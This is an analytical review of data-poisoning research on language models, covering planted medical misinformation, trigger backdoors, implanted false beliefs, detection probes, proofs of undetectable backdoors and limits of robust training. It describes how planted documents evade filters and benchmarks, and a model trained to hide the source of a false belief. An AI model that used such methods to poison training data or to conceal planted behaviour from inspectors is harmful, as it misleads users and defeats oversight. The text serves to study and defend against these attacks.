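Scoring of this kind removes spam, menus and garbled text, but it doesn't test accuracy. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) adapts the scale for medicine and awards points for medical content, low noise, specialist detail, coherent structure and expert synthesis or practical guidance. A competent forgery of a clinical paper could earn all five. The scores may also fail to reflect the loss of good sources. The share of FineWeb's text that passes the educational threshold rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards, even though many reliable publishers began blocking crawlers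 in the later period.

Style affects the scores as well. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles, and about 7% of them then passed the FineWeb-Edu filter after being excluded in their original form. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3 and ran it on 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rated unreliable. It found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. School newspapers from rural and poorer areas scored lower, so the filter excluded honest writing without keeping out unreliable news.

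Graf and colleagues measured the combined effect of rule-based, language and quality filters. Among pages whose text the crawler had captured, 5.5% passed the filters when they contained a planted comment and 7.2% when they contained the original comment. The filters removed most pages in both cases, and the pass rates differed by less than two percentage points.

A filter that examines only the document itself can miss a well-written falsehood. Suppose a guideline sets the dose of a drug at one tablet a day, and a forger publishes a copy with the dose changed to two. The grammar, layout and vocabulary stay the same, and "two tablets a day" is correct for plenty of other drugs. A filter could detect the change only by comparing the document with something outside it.

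Using a stronger model to read the training data would probably help only up to a point, because leading models can also repeat false claims. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that they did this when tested with prompts containing false claims in realistic hospital notes.

### False articles in a medical training set

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine in January 2025, describes how Alber and colleagues planted well-written medical falsehoods in The Pile, a public training set that includes medical papers, books and computer code. They chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of The Pile's documents dealt with these 60 topics, according to TechSpot.

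Researchers had GPT-3.5 write false medical articles and made copies of The Pile in which these articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the text on chosen topics in one field. Models trained on these copies produced more misinformation about the targeted topics. They also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover.

The researchers then reduced the amount of misinformation. In the most quoted version, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, which cost US$5 to generate. Harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers at this level contained wrong information, so the unaltered model presumably made some of the same errors.

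Carew, who summarised the study for other doctors, gives a P value of 0.038 for the increase. If the articles had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur about 4% of the time. Carew also considers the use of a single dataset a significant limitation. The evidence for 0.001% as a threshold is therefore modest, although there were also increases at the larger amounts.

No one altered a commercial model. The paper's estimate that 40,000 articles would do the same to the largest LLaMA 2 model is an extrapolation, and it assumes that the number of articles must grow with the training set. (In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and two British institutes, about 250 documents planted a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes.)

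Five standard medical benchmarks did not distinguish the altered models from the clean ones. This may be largely because a benchmark score averages over a whole field, while planted text can concentrate on a single topic. If 20 of an exam's 1,000 questions concern vaccines, and the false articles make the model wrong on an extra 5% of those, its score falls by one mark in a thousand, which is well within the ordinary variation between two training runs.

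Asking a model directly about the planted fact is a better check but still an incomplete one. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on false statements about capital cities, then had them play a card game that was not in the training data. A model's direct answer about a capital did not reliably predict which card it would pick.

### Checking claims against a reference

Changes to the prompt and further fine-tuning had not removed the harm, so Alber and colleagues screened the models' answers against a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Their program picks out medical phrases in an answer and looks for the corresponding links in the graph. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the malicious content, according to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital.

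That figure is the program's sensitivity, which is measured only on harmful passages. A useful screen must also avoid flagging correct passages, which far outnumber harmful ones in a training set.

A developer could run the same kind of check on documents before training. It should work well for settled, well-documented facts. For example, the reference would have an entry contradicting the claim that a common antibiotic cures viral infections. But the check can't refute claims about subjects the reference doesn't cover. FEVER, a test of automatic fact-checking, labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and claims about new discoveries and obscure subjects mostly get "not enough information".

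If a hospital describes a genuine new eye disease in the same week that a forger invents one, neither will be in the knowledge graph. Rejecting every unlisted claim would prevent the model from learning about the real disease, while accepting unlisted claims would let in the forged one too. The developer could wait for the real disease to be added to the graph, but a model trained before then would know nothing about it. Outdated entries are also a problem, because a paper showing that a treatment is useless will be marked down if the graph still lists that treatment.

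Forgers can choose topics that few others write about. In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and colleagues (2026) describe "data voids", topics with so little text that a hostile group can easily become the leading source. They suggest flagging any topic that mainly little-known sources discuss. That rule would have caught bixonimania, but it would also flag many rare diseases, local events and recent findings, and someone would have to research each one.

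### One document in a million

Suppose someone has planted 1,000 documents in a training set of a billion, and a screen catches 95% of them while wrongly rejecting 1% of the genuine documents. That would be an excellent result for any method described so far.

| | Planted | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 950 | About 10 million |
| Kept | 50 | About 990 million |

About one in 10,500 rejected documents is planted. One person spending a minute on each rejected document to recover the good ones would need more than 80 working years.

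Discarding 1% of the data is tolerable, since the filtering used to build FineWeb-Edu removes 92%, but the damage depends on which documents are lost. If the screen rejects unfamiliar claims most often, the ten million rejected documents will include much of the genuine text on rare subjects, where 50 false documents could outnumber the true ones. The same 50 would have little effect if they were spread across a thousand popular topics.

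A second screen with the same error rates would cut the 50 to two or three if the two screens made unrelated mistakes, but they probably wouldn't. A document that passes the first screen because it is fluent and plausible is more likely than average to pass the second for the same reason. An adversary could also get 1,000 documents past the original screen by planting 20,000 instead of 1,000.

Developers measure the 95% catch rate on false documents they already have. The rate could be far lower against the adversary Graf and colleagues assume, who can run published filters on a draft and revise it until it passes.

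### Training only on vetted text

Developers could train only on text that competent people have checked, instead of the open web. This is the best reply to the base-rate problem because it reduces the number of people who can insert anything. It may well be the right choice for a narrow medical tool.

Paying people just to read a general model's training data would be enormously expensive. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 5,000 working years to read the smallest typical training set, of 200 billion tokens, and about 500,000 to read the largest. Checking the claims would take much longer. A developer could instead rely on text already vetted by journals, publishers and encyclopedias, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues doubt that enough of it exists, and some of those publishers now block crawlers.

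Some models are trained on restricted sources. The Common Pile and Common Corpus are large public collections that try to avoid copyright problems, but copyright status has no bearing on accuracy. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a training set made entirely of model-generated text. An automatic grader placed it among the best sets for safety and integrity, level with one drawn from Wikipedia. A grader can judge these qualities from the text. Generated text may also carry over errors from the model that wrote it, so SYNTH still requires vetting, but at a different point in the process.

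Vetted text also contains errors. TechSpot notes that PubMed, the main index of medical research, includes treatments and tests that better evidence has replaced. Nobody planted these maliciously, and most were the accepted view when they appeared. The Cureus article would have qualified for most vetted collections until its retraction. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a single copy of English Wikipedia could have contained false edits in 6.5% of its articles if editors had taken no further precautions. The researchers expected account bans and limits on editing to keep the real share lower.

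Even if every training document were true, a model could still give false answers. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared two ways of choosing examples for fine-tuning. The first kept only claims supported by outside documents, which made the examples fully accurate by the study's own measure. The second kept claims that the model's internal signals marked as likely to be true, which let in more errors but produced the more accurate model. A plausible explanation is that training a model on true but unfamiliar facts encourages it to answer confidently on other topics where it lacks the relevant information. The study tested ordinary factual errors, not planted ones.

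### People who post false text for crawlers

Some people now openly try to get false text into training sets, so developers can no longer assume it comes only from honest mistakes and a few academic experiments. In January 2026, a group that includes people who work in AI development launched Poison Fountain. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that the project asks website owners to link to pages of incorrect or harmful material for AI crawlers to collect. A Reddit community devoted to the subject started the same month and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says the wider movement aims to make future models less useful.

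Their success is much less certain. The best-known case is a set of Reddit posts claiming that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after the vice president bit him. For a time, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary presented the death as fact. The error almost certainly came from retrieval rather than training, and it appears to have since disappeared. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that such attacks are "pretty effective", but he gave no measurements, and the article doesn't describe any model that learned a falsehood by training on the group's posts.

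Reddit has left the community alone on the grounds that it is clearly satire. People can recognize the satire, but training treats a joke like any other text. The groups need volunteers to find and spread their material, so developers can find it too and delete every exact copy. Reworded copies would be harder to remove.

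## How many false documents it takes, and how to check a trained model

A screen that catches 95% of 1,000 planted documents leaves 50 in the training set. Whether those 50 can do any harm depends on their purpose. About 250 documents are enough to make a model produce nonsense after a secret phrase. In the most thorough experiment so far, it took thousands to make a model treat a false statement as true and stand by it under questioning.

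### Planted preferences after fine-tuning

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether text planted in pretraining still affects a model's answers after fine-tuning has turned it into a chatbot. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (weights), on 100 billion tokens each. The planted text made up 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data, first on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

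Three of their four attacks were *backdoors*, planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The fourth, belief manipulation, needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the subject. The researchers chose 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. They wrote 50 questions for each comparison and kept ten of them for testing. The attack succeeded on a question if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the other answer.

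After both rounds of fine-tuning, the models still consistently leaned towards the planted answers, on facts as well as products. The lean was far from total, as the paper plots the increase on a scale that ends at 25 percentage points. Model size made no clear difference. The gibberish backdoor survived fine-tuning with only 0.001% of the data planted, but it was the only attack the researchers tried at lower rates.

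An adversary would have to insert 10 billion tokens to reach 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token training set. But the planted text covered 100 comparisons, so each had about a million tokens if the split was equal. That figure is more useful for someone worried about a single false statement.

### The 250-document result

A larger training set is safer if an adversary needs to control a fixed share of it. It gives no extra protection if a fixed number of documents is enough, and it makes those documents easier to hide. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested which is true in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, and the researchers ran every combination three times.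 The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but it worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest model. The number of planted examples also mattered far more than their share of the training data in two other tests. One used a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, and the other used planted fine-tuning examples to make a model comply with harmful requests. In the fine-tuning test, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate.

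Making a model repeat a falsehood may take more than 250 web pages. A secret trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other document trains the model to continue it differently, whereas a false claim about vaccines has to compete with an enormous amount of accurate text. Producing gibberish is also easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents. They did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic fine-tuning, but the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text.

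A false claim on a subject that nobody else writes about, as with bixonimania in April 2024, is closer to the trigger case.

### Does the constant number hold for beliefs?

Graf and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained five small models on text that contained planted comments favouring one of two rival companies, for example Boeing over Airbus. They varied the share of planted text and kept the amount of training text in proportion to the model's size, at about 40 tokens per parameter. Multiplying the share by the amount of training text gives the number of planted tokens each model trained on, and some of the models had nearly the same number.

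| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | About 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | About 280,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | About 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | About 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

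The shift is how much more often a model preferred the favoured company on new questions than a clean model of the same size did. Before fine-tuning, about 270,000 planted tokens shifted both models by roughly ten percentage points, although those tokens made up a ten times smaller share of the larger model's training data. About 2.7 million tokens shifted both by roughly eighteen points. So for a simple preference, the number of planted tokens seems to matter more than their share, as it did for the gibberish backdoor.

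The pattern did not hold after fine-tuning, because larger models lost much more of the effect. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuning reduced the shift at the 0.1% rate from 19 points to 2.6. When the comments had no labels marking question and answer, no effect remained. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only three pairs of companies and models far smaller than commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so a developer can't count on fine-tuning to remove them.

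### When true and false statements compete

*Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) tested facts that models already know, whereas a preference for Boeing doesn't contradict any established fact. The researchers further trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on statements of 52 facts, written in styles from social media to academic prose. Each fact had a plausible false version, such as Marseille as the capital of France or 8 as the square root of 49. The researchers varied how many of the statements were false.

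| False share of the statements about these facts | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and about 64% in the largest model |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% up, but its results support that figure only at 90% and above. These percentages are shares of the text about particular facts, so they can't be compared with the 0.1% of all training text that Zhang and colleagues planted. They are closer than a share of all training text to what a useful threat model would limit.

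Models often preferred the true answer for a long stretch of training, then switched to the false one within a few checkpoints. When all the statements were false, a visible shift came after about 100,000 tokens. A developer who tests halfway through an update and finds nothing wrong has therefore learned little about the finished model.

The training shifted the model more on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, which is surprising if competing text protects a fact. The likely reason is that the new training text contained only the 52 facts in their true and false versions. The many older pages that name Paris had shaped the model earlier, but they were not in the new text to counter the false version. The experiment therefore resembles a regular update on fresh web text more than it resembles pretraining.

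True statements also have an advantage in pretraining because they are consistent with each other. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models on contradictory data and found that this advantage largely depends on the errors being inconsistent. When the errors followed a single coherent false rule, none of its models filtered the rule out. These experiments used artificially generated errors, and false claims about medicine may behave differently. If the result carries over, false documents that agree with each other are harder to outweigh than documents with unrelated errors.

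The same paper shows that the choice of measure can exaggerate how reliably a model favors the correct answer. A model with 86 million parameters rated the correct answer as more likely than one sampled error in 77.6% of comparisons, but it gave the correct answer only 59.0% of the probability when every possible error was included. Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues also compared two answers at a time, so their percentages measure a preference between two options, not how often a user would read the false one.

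### Three tests of belief depth

A model can repeat a false statement without using it for anything else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures *belief depth*, which is how far a planted fact spreads through a model's other answers and how well it withstands challenge. The tests were meant for safety research, where it can be useful to make a model believe something false about its situation, but they also suit an inspector who suspects that someone has planted a fact.

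For most of their tests, they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, on one false fact at a time. The training data for each fact was 40,000 synthetic documents that treated it as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One of the 24 false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C).

The first test is *generality*, or whether the model uses the planted fact when nobody mentions it. The researchers asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The planted fact affects the maintenance estimate only indirectly, since hotter ovens wear out sooner and so need more maintenance. Another model judged whether each answer was consistent with the planted fact that cakes bake at 450°F.

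*Robustness* is whether the model keeps the belief when challenged. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a passage that gave the false temperature, and had a second model argue with the model for four turns. Letting the model reason for longer made little difference. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, noted that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

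The third test examines the model's *internal representations*, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. The researchers trained a probe, a simple program that learns to tell true statements from false ones using only these numbers. They trained it on general knowledge, then applied it to the planted facts. For most of these facts, the probe classed the planted version as true and the real one as false.

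Training on documents did well on all three tests for most facts, though how well it worked depended on how plausible the fact was. A model given the false fact in its prompt used it in answers but often stopped using it when challenged. Editing the weights directly, with a method that changes one association at a time, did poorly on all three tests.

| Kind of false fact | Example | After training on documents |
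|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Held under challenge, but the original model often gave the false version too |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Held under challenge |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held under challenge |
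| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge |

The gravity example shows why one test is not enough. A model trained on it used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

When the researchers varied the number of documents, 500 had little effect. The false fact usually began to appear in answers between 2,000 and 10,000 documents (1 million to 5 million tokens), and facts that contradict basic knowledge needed more. The lower end matches the roughly one million tokens per comparison in Zhang and colleagues' pretraining runs, but the studies' designs are so different that this may be a coincidence.

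Slocum and colleagues' figure of thousands of documents doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' figure of 250. The two experiments trained models at different stages and aimed for different results, and Slocum and colleagues' documents were shorter, at about 500 tokens compared with 1,680. There is also no firm threshold for the number of distinct documents. For the more plausible facts, training several times on a smaller set worked about as well.

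Models learned the false fact about equally well from documents that cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all. Developers therefore can't assume that a model learns during training to discount claims from obscure sources.

### Belief on demand

Slocum and colleagues had to train a new model for each false fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to accept any statement placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, and put the relevant fact in the tag before each document. They then tested the model on facts not used in training.

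An answer counted as belief only if it acted on the statement and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model's belief rate was 0.09. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The variety of facts seems to matter more than the number of documents about each. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, going from one document per fact to 500 raised the rate only from 0.21 to 0.32.

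Training made the model go along with the false statement more often and say where the statement came from much less often. In that smaller experiment, the original model went along with the statement in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without giving the source. A phrase such as "according to the facts provided" gives the user some warning.

The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and belief was lower for false facts from two public datasets. When a user twice told the model that authoritative sources disagreed with a false fact, it also backed down more often than a model trained on that one fact.

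To check whether the trained model still registered the false statement as false and merely went along with it, Sutradhar and Roger read its internal states with a tool called a Jacobian lens. A language model computes its output in layers, and the lens translates the numbers in a middle layer into the words they make more probable. They counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect". In the original model, these words came up far more often when the tag held a false statement than when it held a true one. In the trained model, they were about as rare with a false statement as with a true one. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only going along with the statement, but the count would miss any sign of doubt that the lens doesn't translate into one of the listed words.

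They are more cautious about a version of the model that they trained further, rewarding it for acting on the statement and for never mentioning the tag in its answer or written reasoning. The belief rate measures exactly those two things, so a higher score could mean deeper belief or only that the model had learned to stop mentioning the tag. A developer would face the same problem after finding a planted falsehood and training the model until it passed the test that had exposed it.

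The tag in this experiment is in effect a trigger, and an inspector who did not know about it might notice little unusual about the model. The researchers chose training settings that left the model's beliefs unchanged when the tag was absent, and its scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within the normal variation.

### Checking for a known falsehood

An inspector who knows which statement to look for can ask the model about it, but the answer can mislead in either direction. In the card game about capitals from *Misinformation Without Triggers*, a fixed program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions and uses the answers to pick one of eight city cards. After training on 1,000 false statements per capital, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons, but the program picked the false capital's card in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games.

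With 500 false statements per capital, some errors were in the opposite direction. The smallest model's answers moved the program from the true card to the false one on 63 boards. On 26 of those boards, the model still preferred the true capital in a direct comparison, so an inspector who relied on direct questions would have missed all 26 errors.

Retraining on the truth did not reliably repair the damage. In one experiment, models were trained on false statements in place of the true ones, then corrected. They again preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but scored only 10.8% on the game, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never trained on the false statements scored 88.4% after the same correction. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, as is more typical of the web, corrected models scored 82.7%. The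 large loss was seen in only three runs of one small model, so it shows that such damage can happen but doesn't establish that it is common.

The same study used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts had claimed that police in New South Wales arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, 24 of them on charges over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from the posts, then asked it for summaries and briefings. It asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

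Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests. A search for 183 would have missed more than half of the answers that repeated the false story. An inspector therefore has to check the claim in several forms, using both direct questions and tasks that depend on it. The inspector also has to compare the results with those of a similar model that never trained on the false text.

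### Looking for an unknown one

An inspector usually has no list of which topics to check. If an adversary has planted a falsehood on one topic out of a million, an inspector who tests 3,000 topics at random has a 0.3% chance of testing that topic. Broad benchmarks are no better at finding the falsehood, as Alber and colleagues found with their vaccine articles. It makes sense to start with topics that few people write about or that somebody would profit from distorting, but an adversary can choose a topic that fits neither description.

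A program can run internal probes over any number of statements, but the probes don't catch every false fact. In a demanding test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and trained probes to separate false statements from true ones across many subjects. The probes caught most of the false facts but missed most of the plausible ones, which a reader is also least likely to question: all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The researchers could train these probes because they knew which facts they had planted, something an outside inspector would not know.

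Backdoors are even harder to detect, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) gives a proof. In its example, a customer pays an outside company to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into approvals and refusals. A dishonest company can keep a secret key that lets it get the answer it wants by slightly changing any application.

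They first prove that the company can add such a backdoor to any classifier. A tester who can only submit inputs, and who works for a feasible amount of time, has a negligible chance of finding one on which the altered and original classifiers disagree. The proof assumes that unforgeable digital signatures exist, which most cryptographers accept. The altered classifier checks whether an input carries a hidden signature and changes its answer only if the input has one. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature.

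A tester who could read the program might spot the signature check. The second theorem covers that case for one training method, random Fourier features. The company follows the method but tampers with its random numbers, and the resulting classifier is indistinguishable from an honestly trained one, even to a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The proof relies on a stronger assumption, that a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is hard to solve.

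Both theorems describe limits on what is computationally feasible, and both concern classifiers and an adversary who controls the training. Someone who can only publish web pages has much less power, and neither theorem proves that such a person could plant an undetectable backdoor in a language model. But the theorems do rule out a general inspection method that could certify any model as free of backdoors, regardless of who trained it. An inspection that finds no backdoor shows only that those particular tests failed to find one.

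A falsehood that affects everyone can't be hidden this way, because it does its harm in answers to ordinary questions, but an inspector still has to know what to ask. An adversary can create both problems at once by planting a falsehood that appears only after a trigger.

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) prove this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* for tasks whose right answers follow certain mathematical patterns. Suppose the right answer is always three times the input, and somebody has planted the answer 100 for the input 5. A user who wants the answer for 5 picks a random number, say 12, and asks for the answers to 17 and 12. The model gives 51 and 36, and the difference, 15, is the right answer for 5. The model never receives the input 5, so the planted answer never appears. This works with high probability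 as long as the model is right about nearly all inputs, and the user doesn't need to know whether there is a backdoor.

The method works only when the right answers to different questions are related in a known way. Most facts, such as whether a disease exists, have no such relation. For those, inspecting the finished model cannot provide a proof, so a developer who wants one has to get it from the training procedure, for example through a certificate that holds against a set number of planted documents.

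## Training methods that tolerate some false data

A developer can choose a training method that limits the damage from false documents. This matters because some will get past any screen, and no inspection of the finished model is certain to find their effects. For simple learning problems, mathematicians have proved how much false data any method can tolerate. Some methods can also guarantee that planted documents, up to a set number, could not have changed a particular answer.

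### A limit on average accuracy

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied programs that learn from examples to sort things into two groups. They presented the work in 1988 and published it in full in 1993. Each example has a fixed chance of coming from an adversary, who knows the correct rule and everything the program has computed so far, and who may supply anything at all. For the program to reach an error rate below e, the adversary's share of the examples must be below

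e / (1 + e)

Roughly speaking, the share of bad data has to be smaller than the error rate the developer is willing to accept. For an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.01/1.01, or 0.99%. For 10%, it is 9.1%.

The proof relies on two worlds that produce the same data, like the argument about the two preprints. Suppose a program is learning to recognise genuine banknotes. One common design is genuine in both worlds. Of two rare designs, red is genuine and blue is forged in world A, and the reverse is true in world B. In world A, the program receives 10,000 honest examples of genuine notes, 9,900 common and 100 red, and the adversary adds 100 blue notes labelled as genuine. In world B, the honest examples include 100 blue notes, and the adversary adds 100 red ones. The program gets the same 10,100 examples either way, and the adversary supplied 0.99% of them. The adversary corrupts the examples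 of forgeries in the same way. If the program picks the wrong rare design, it misjudges 1% of genuine notes, so it fails to get below 1%.

This works for any problem with two possible rules and four inputs, where both rules accept one input, both reject another, and each rule accepts one that the other rejects. Nearly every problem worth learning meets that condition. Neither more computing power nor more data helps. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* adds that the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the share of bad examples approaches e/(1 + e).

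The limit is this strict because the adversary can choose what the bad examples contain. Kearns and Li point out that some programs can cope with error rates close to 50% if the errors are random mislabellings. In their model, though, chance decides which examples the adversary gets to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues call this "malicious noise" in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), and use "nasty noise" for an adversary who also chooses which examples to corrupt. Posting false web pages is closer to malicious noise because the poster can't remove the true ones, while editing Wikipedia is closer to nasty noise because an editor can replace a particular true sentence.

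Programs that learn only from positive examples tolerate much less false data. For rules that combine up to n yes-or-no conditions, Kearns and Li prove that the share of bad examples has to stay below e/(n − 1), where e is the target error rate. With 101 conditions and a target error rate of 10%, the limit is 0.1%. Web text loosely resembles this case, because people mostly write what they think is true and seldom publish lists of falsehoods labelled as false.

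The small planted shares in real experiments are not reassuring, because Kearns and Li's formula describes only the average error over all questions. At the smallest share in the 250-document experiment, 0.00016%, the formula would still allow an average error as low as about one answer in 600,000, but those errors could all be about the same disease.

### Averages with dishonest contributors

El-Mhamdi and colleagues look for a limit in the way large models train. For each piece of text, the training program computes a *gradient*, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to each weight. It averages the gradients from many texts and adjusts the weights by the result. An ordinary average gives no protection, because one extreme gradient can move it any distance. Robust averages limit this effect. For example, the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance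 to all the gradients, and a clipped mean shortens any gradient above a set length before averaging.

Suppose N people contribute, f of them are poisoners, and every honest contribution lies within a distance Δ of zero. The theorem in the paper implies that no method, however clever, can guarantee to estimate the honest average with an error smaller than

Δ × f / (N − f)

In a group of ten contributors, one is a poisoner. Nine send −1 and one sends +1. If the +1 is fake, the honest average is −1. If one of the −1s is fake, the honest contributions are eight −1s and one +1, which average −0.78. The ten numbers are the same in both cases, so the safest estimate is halfway between the two averages. It is off by about 0.11 either way, which matches the formula's 1/9.

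The error therefore grows with the share of poisoners and with Δ, which reflects how much honest people can differ. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be made secure if most contributors are honest and each supplies plenty of data of the same kind. They argue that language is different, because one honest person may complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with Roger Federer and another with Serena Williams.

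They also calculate that if one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has a trillion parameters, the squared error can't be brought below a million. This assumes that honest contributions can have a length of about a million, so an error of 1,000 (the square root of a million) is only a thousandth of that length. However, a small error can still do harm if the poisoners choose its direction.

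### From averages to language models

The step from averages to language models is the weakest part of the argument. The simplest kind of learning is fitting one point to a set of points by least squares, and the best fit is their average. A method that secured every learning problem would therefore have to secure averages, and the theorem rules that out beyond a certain accuracy. El-Mhamdi and colleagues base their analogy between averages and language models on this result.

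But the proof only rules out a method that works for every learning problem. Predicting text is a single, highly structured problem and could be one of the easier ones. The argument also depends on poisoned text being as harmful as gradients that an adversary writes directly. The cited proof of this covers linear and logistic regression, two simple statistical models. It also assumes that the loss is convex, meaning roughly that it has a single valley, whereas a language model's loss is not convex.

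*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) describes a case where the limit doesn't apply. If a model has enough parameters to fit every honest contributor's data at once, then every honest contributor's gradient is zero at the best setting of the weights. Differences between honest contributors no longer hide the poisoners' influence, and training can converge to the right solution. This is a serious objection to applying the limit to large language models, which have a great many parameters. The condition probably doesn't hold for the tennis question, since no set of probabilities suits both fans perfectly. It comes closer to holding for the capital of France, on which honest sources agree. The limit on averages is thus likely to matter more for opinions and style than for well-documented facts.

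Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, who include three of El-Mhamdi's co-authors, argue in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) that the established lower bounds for contributors with differing data are "essentially vacuous" and match experiments poorly. They use a more realistic description of how contributors differ to derive a new lower bound and a method that achieves it, and to show that training can break down before poisoners make up half of the contributors. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) derives another minimum error from two problems that look identical after robust averaging. There is therefore good evidence that such limits exist, but nobody has worked out how large they are for a language model.

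### Model size and the dose of poison

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proves that more parameters can make a model easier to poison, even when training uses the geometric median or a clipped mean. The result concerns linear and logistic regression with D parameters, H honest examples and P poisoned ones. If

D ≥ 169 × H² / P²

then poisoners can, with high probability, choose examples that make any model they like a resting point of training, where the robust average of the gradients is zero. Solving for the dose gives P/H ≥ 13/√D.

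| Parameters in the regression | Poisoned examples per 100,000 honest ones |
|---|---|
| 1.7 million | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 41 |
| 1 trillion | 1.3 |

Hoang estimates that each poisoned example can mislead a model about √D times as much as an honest one informs it, where D is the number of dimensions in which the model can be adjusted. When there are very many dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. Each honest example therefore pulls the model only very slightly towards the right answer and mostly in unrelated directions, whereas poisoners can make all their examples pull the same way. To do this, they need control over the whole example. Poisoners who can only change labels do far less harm.

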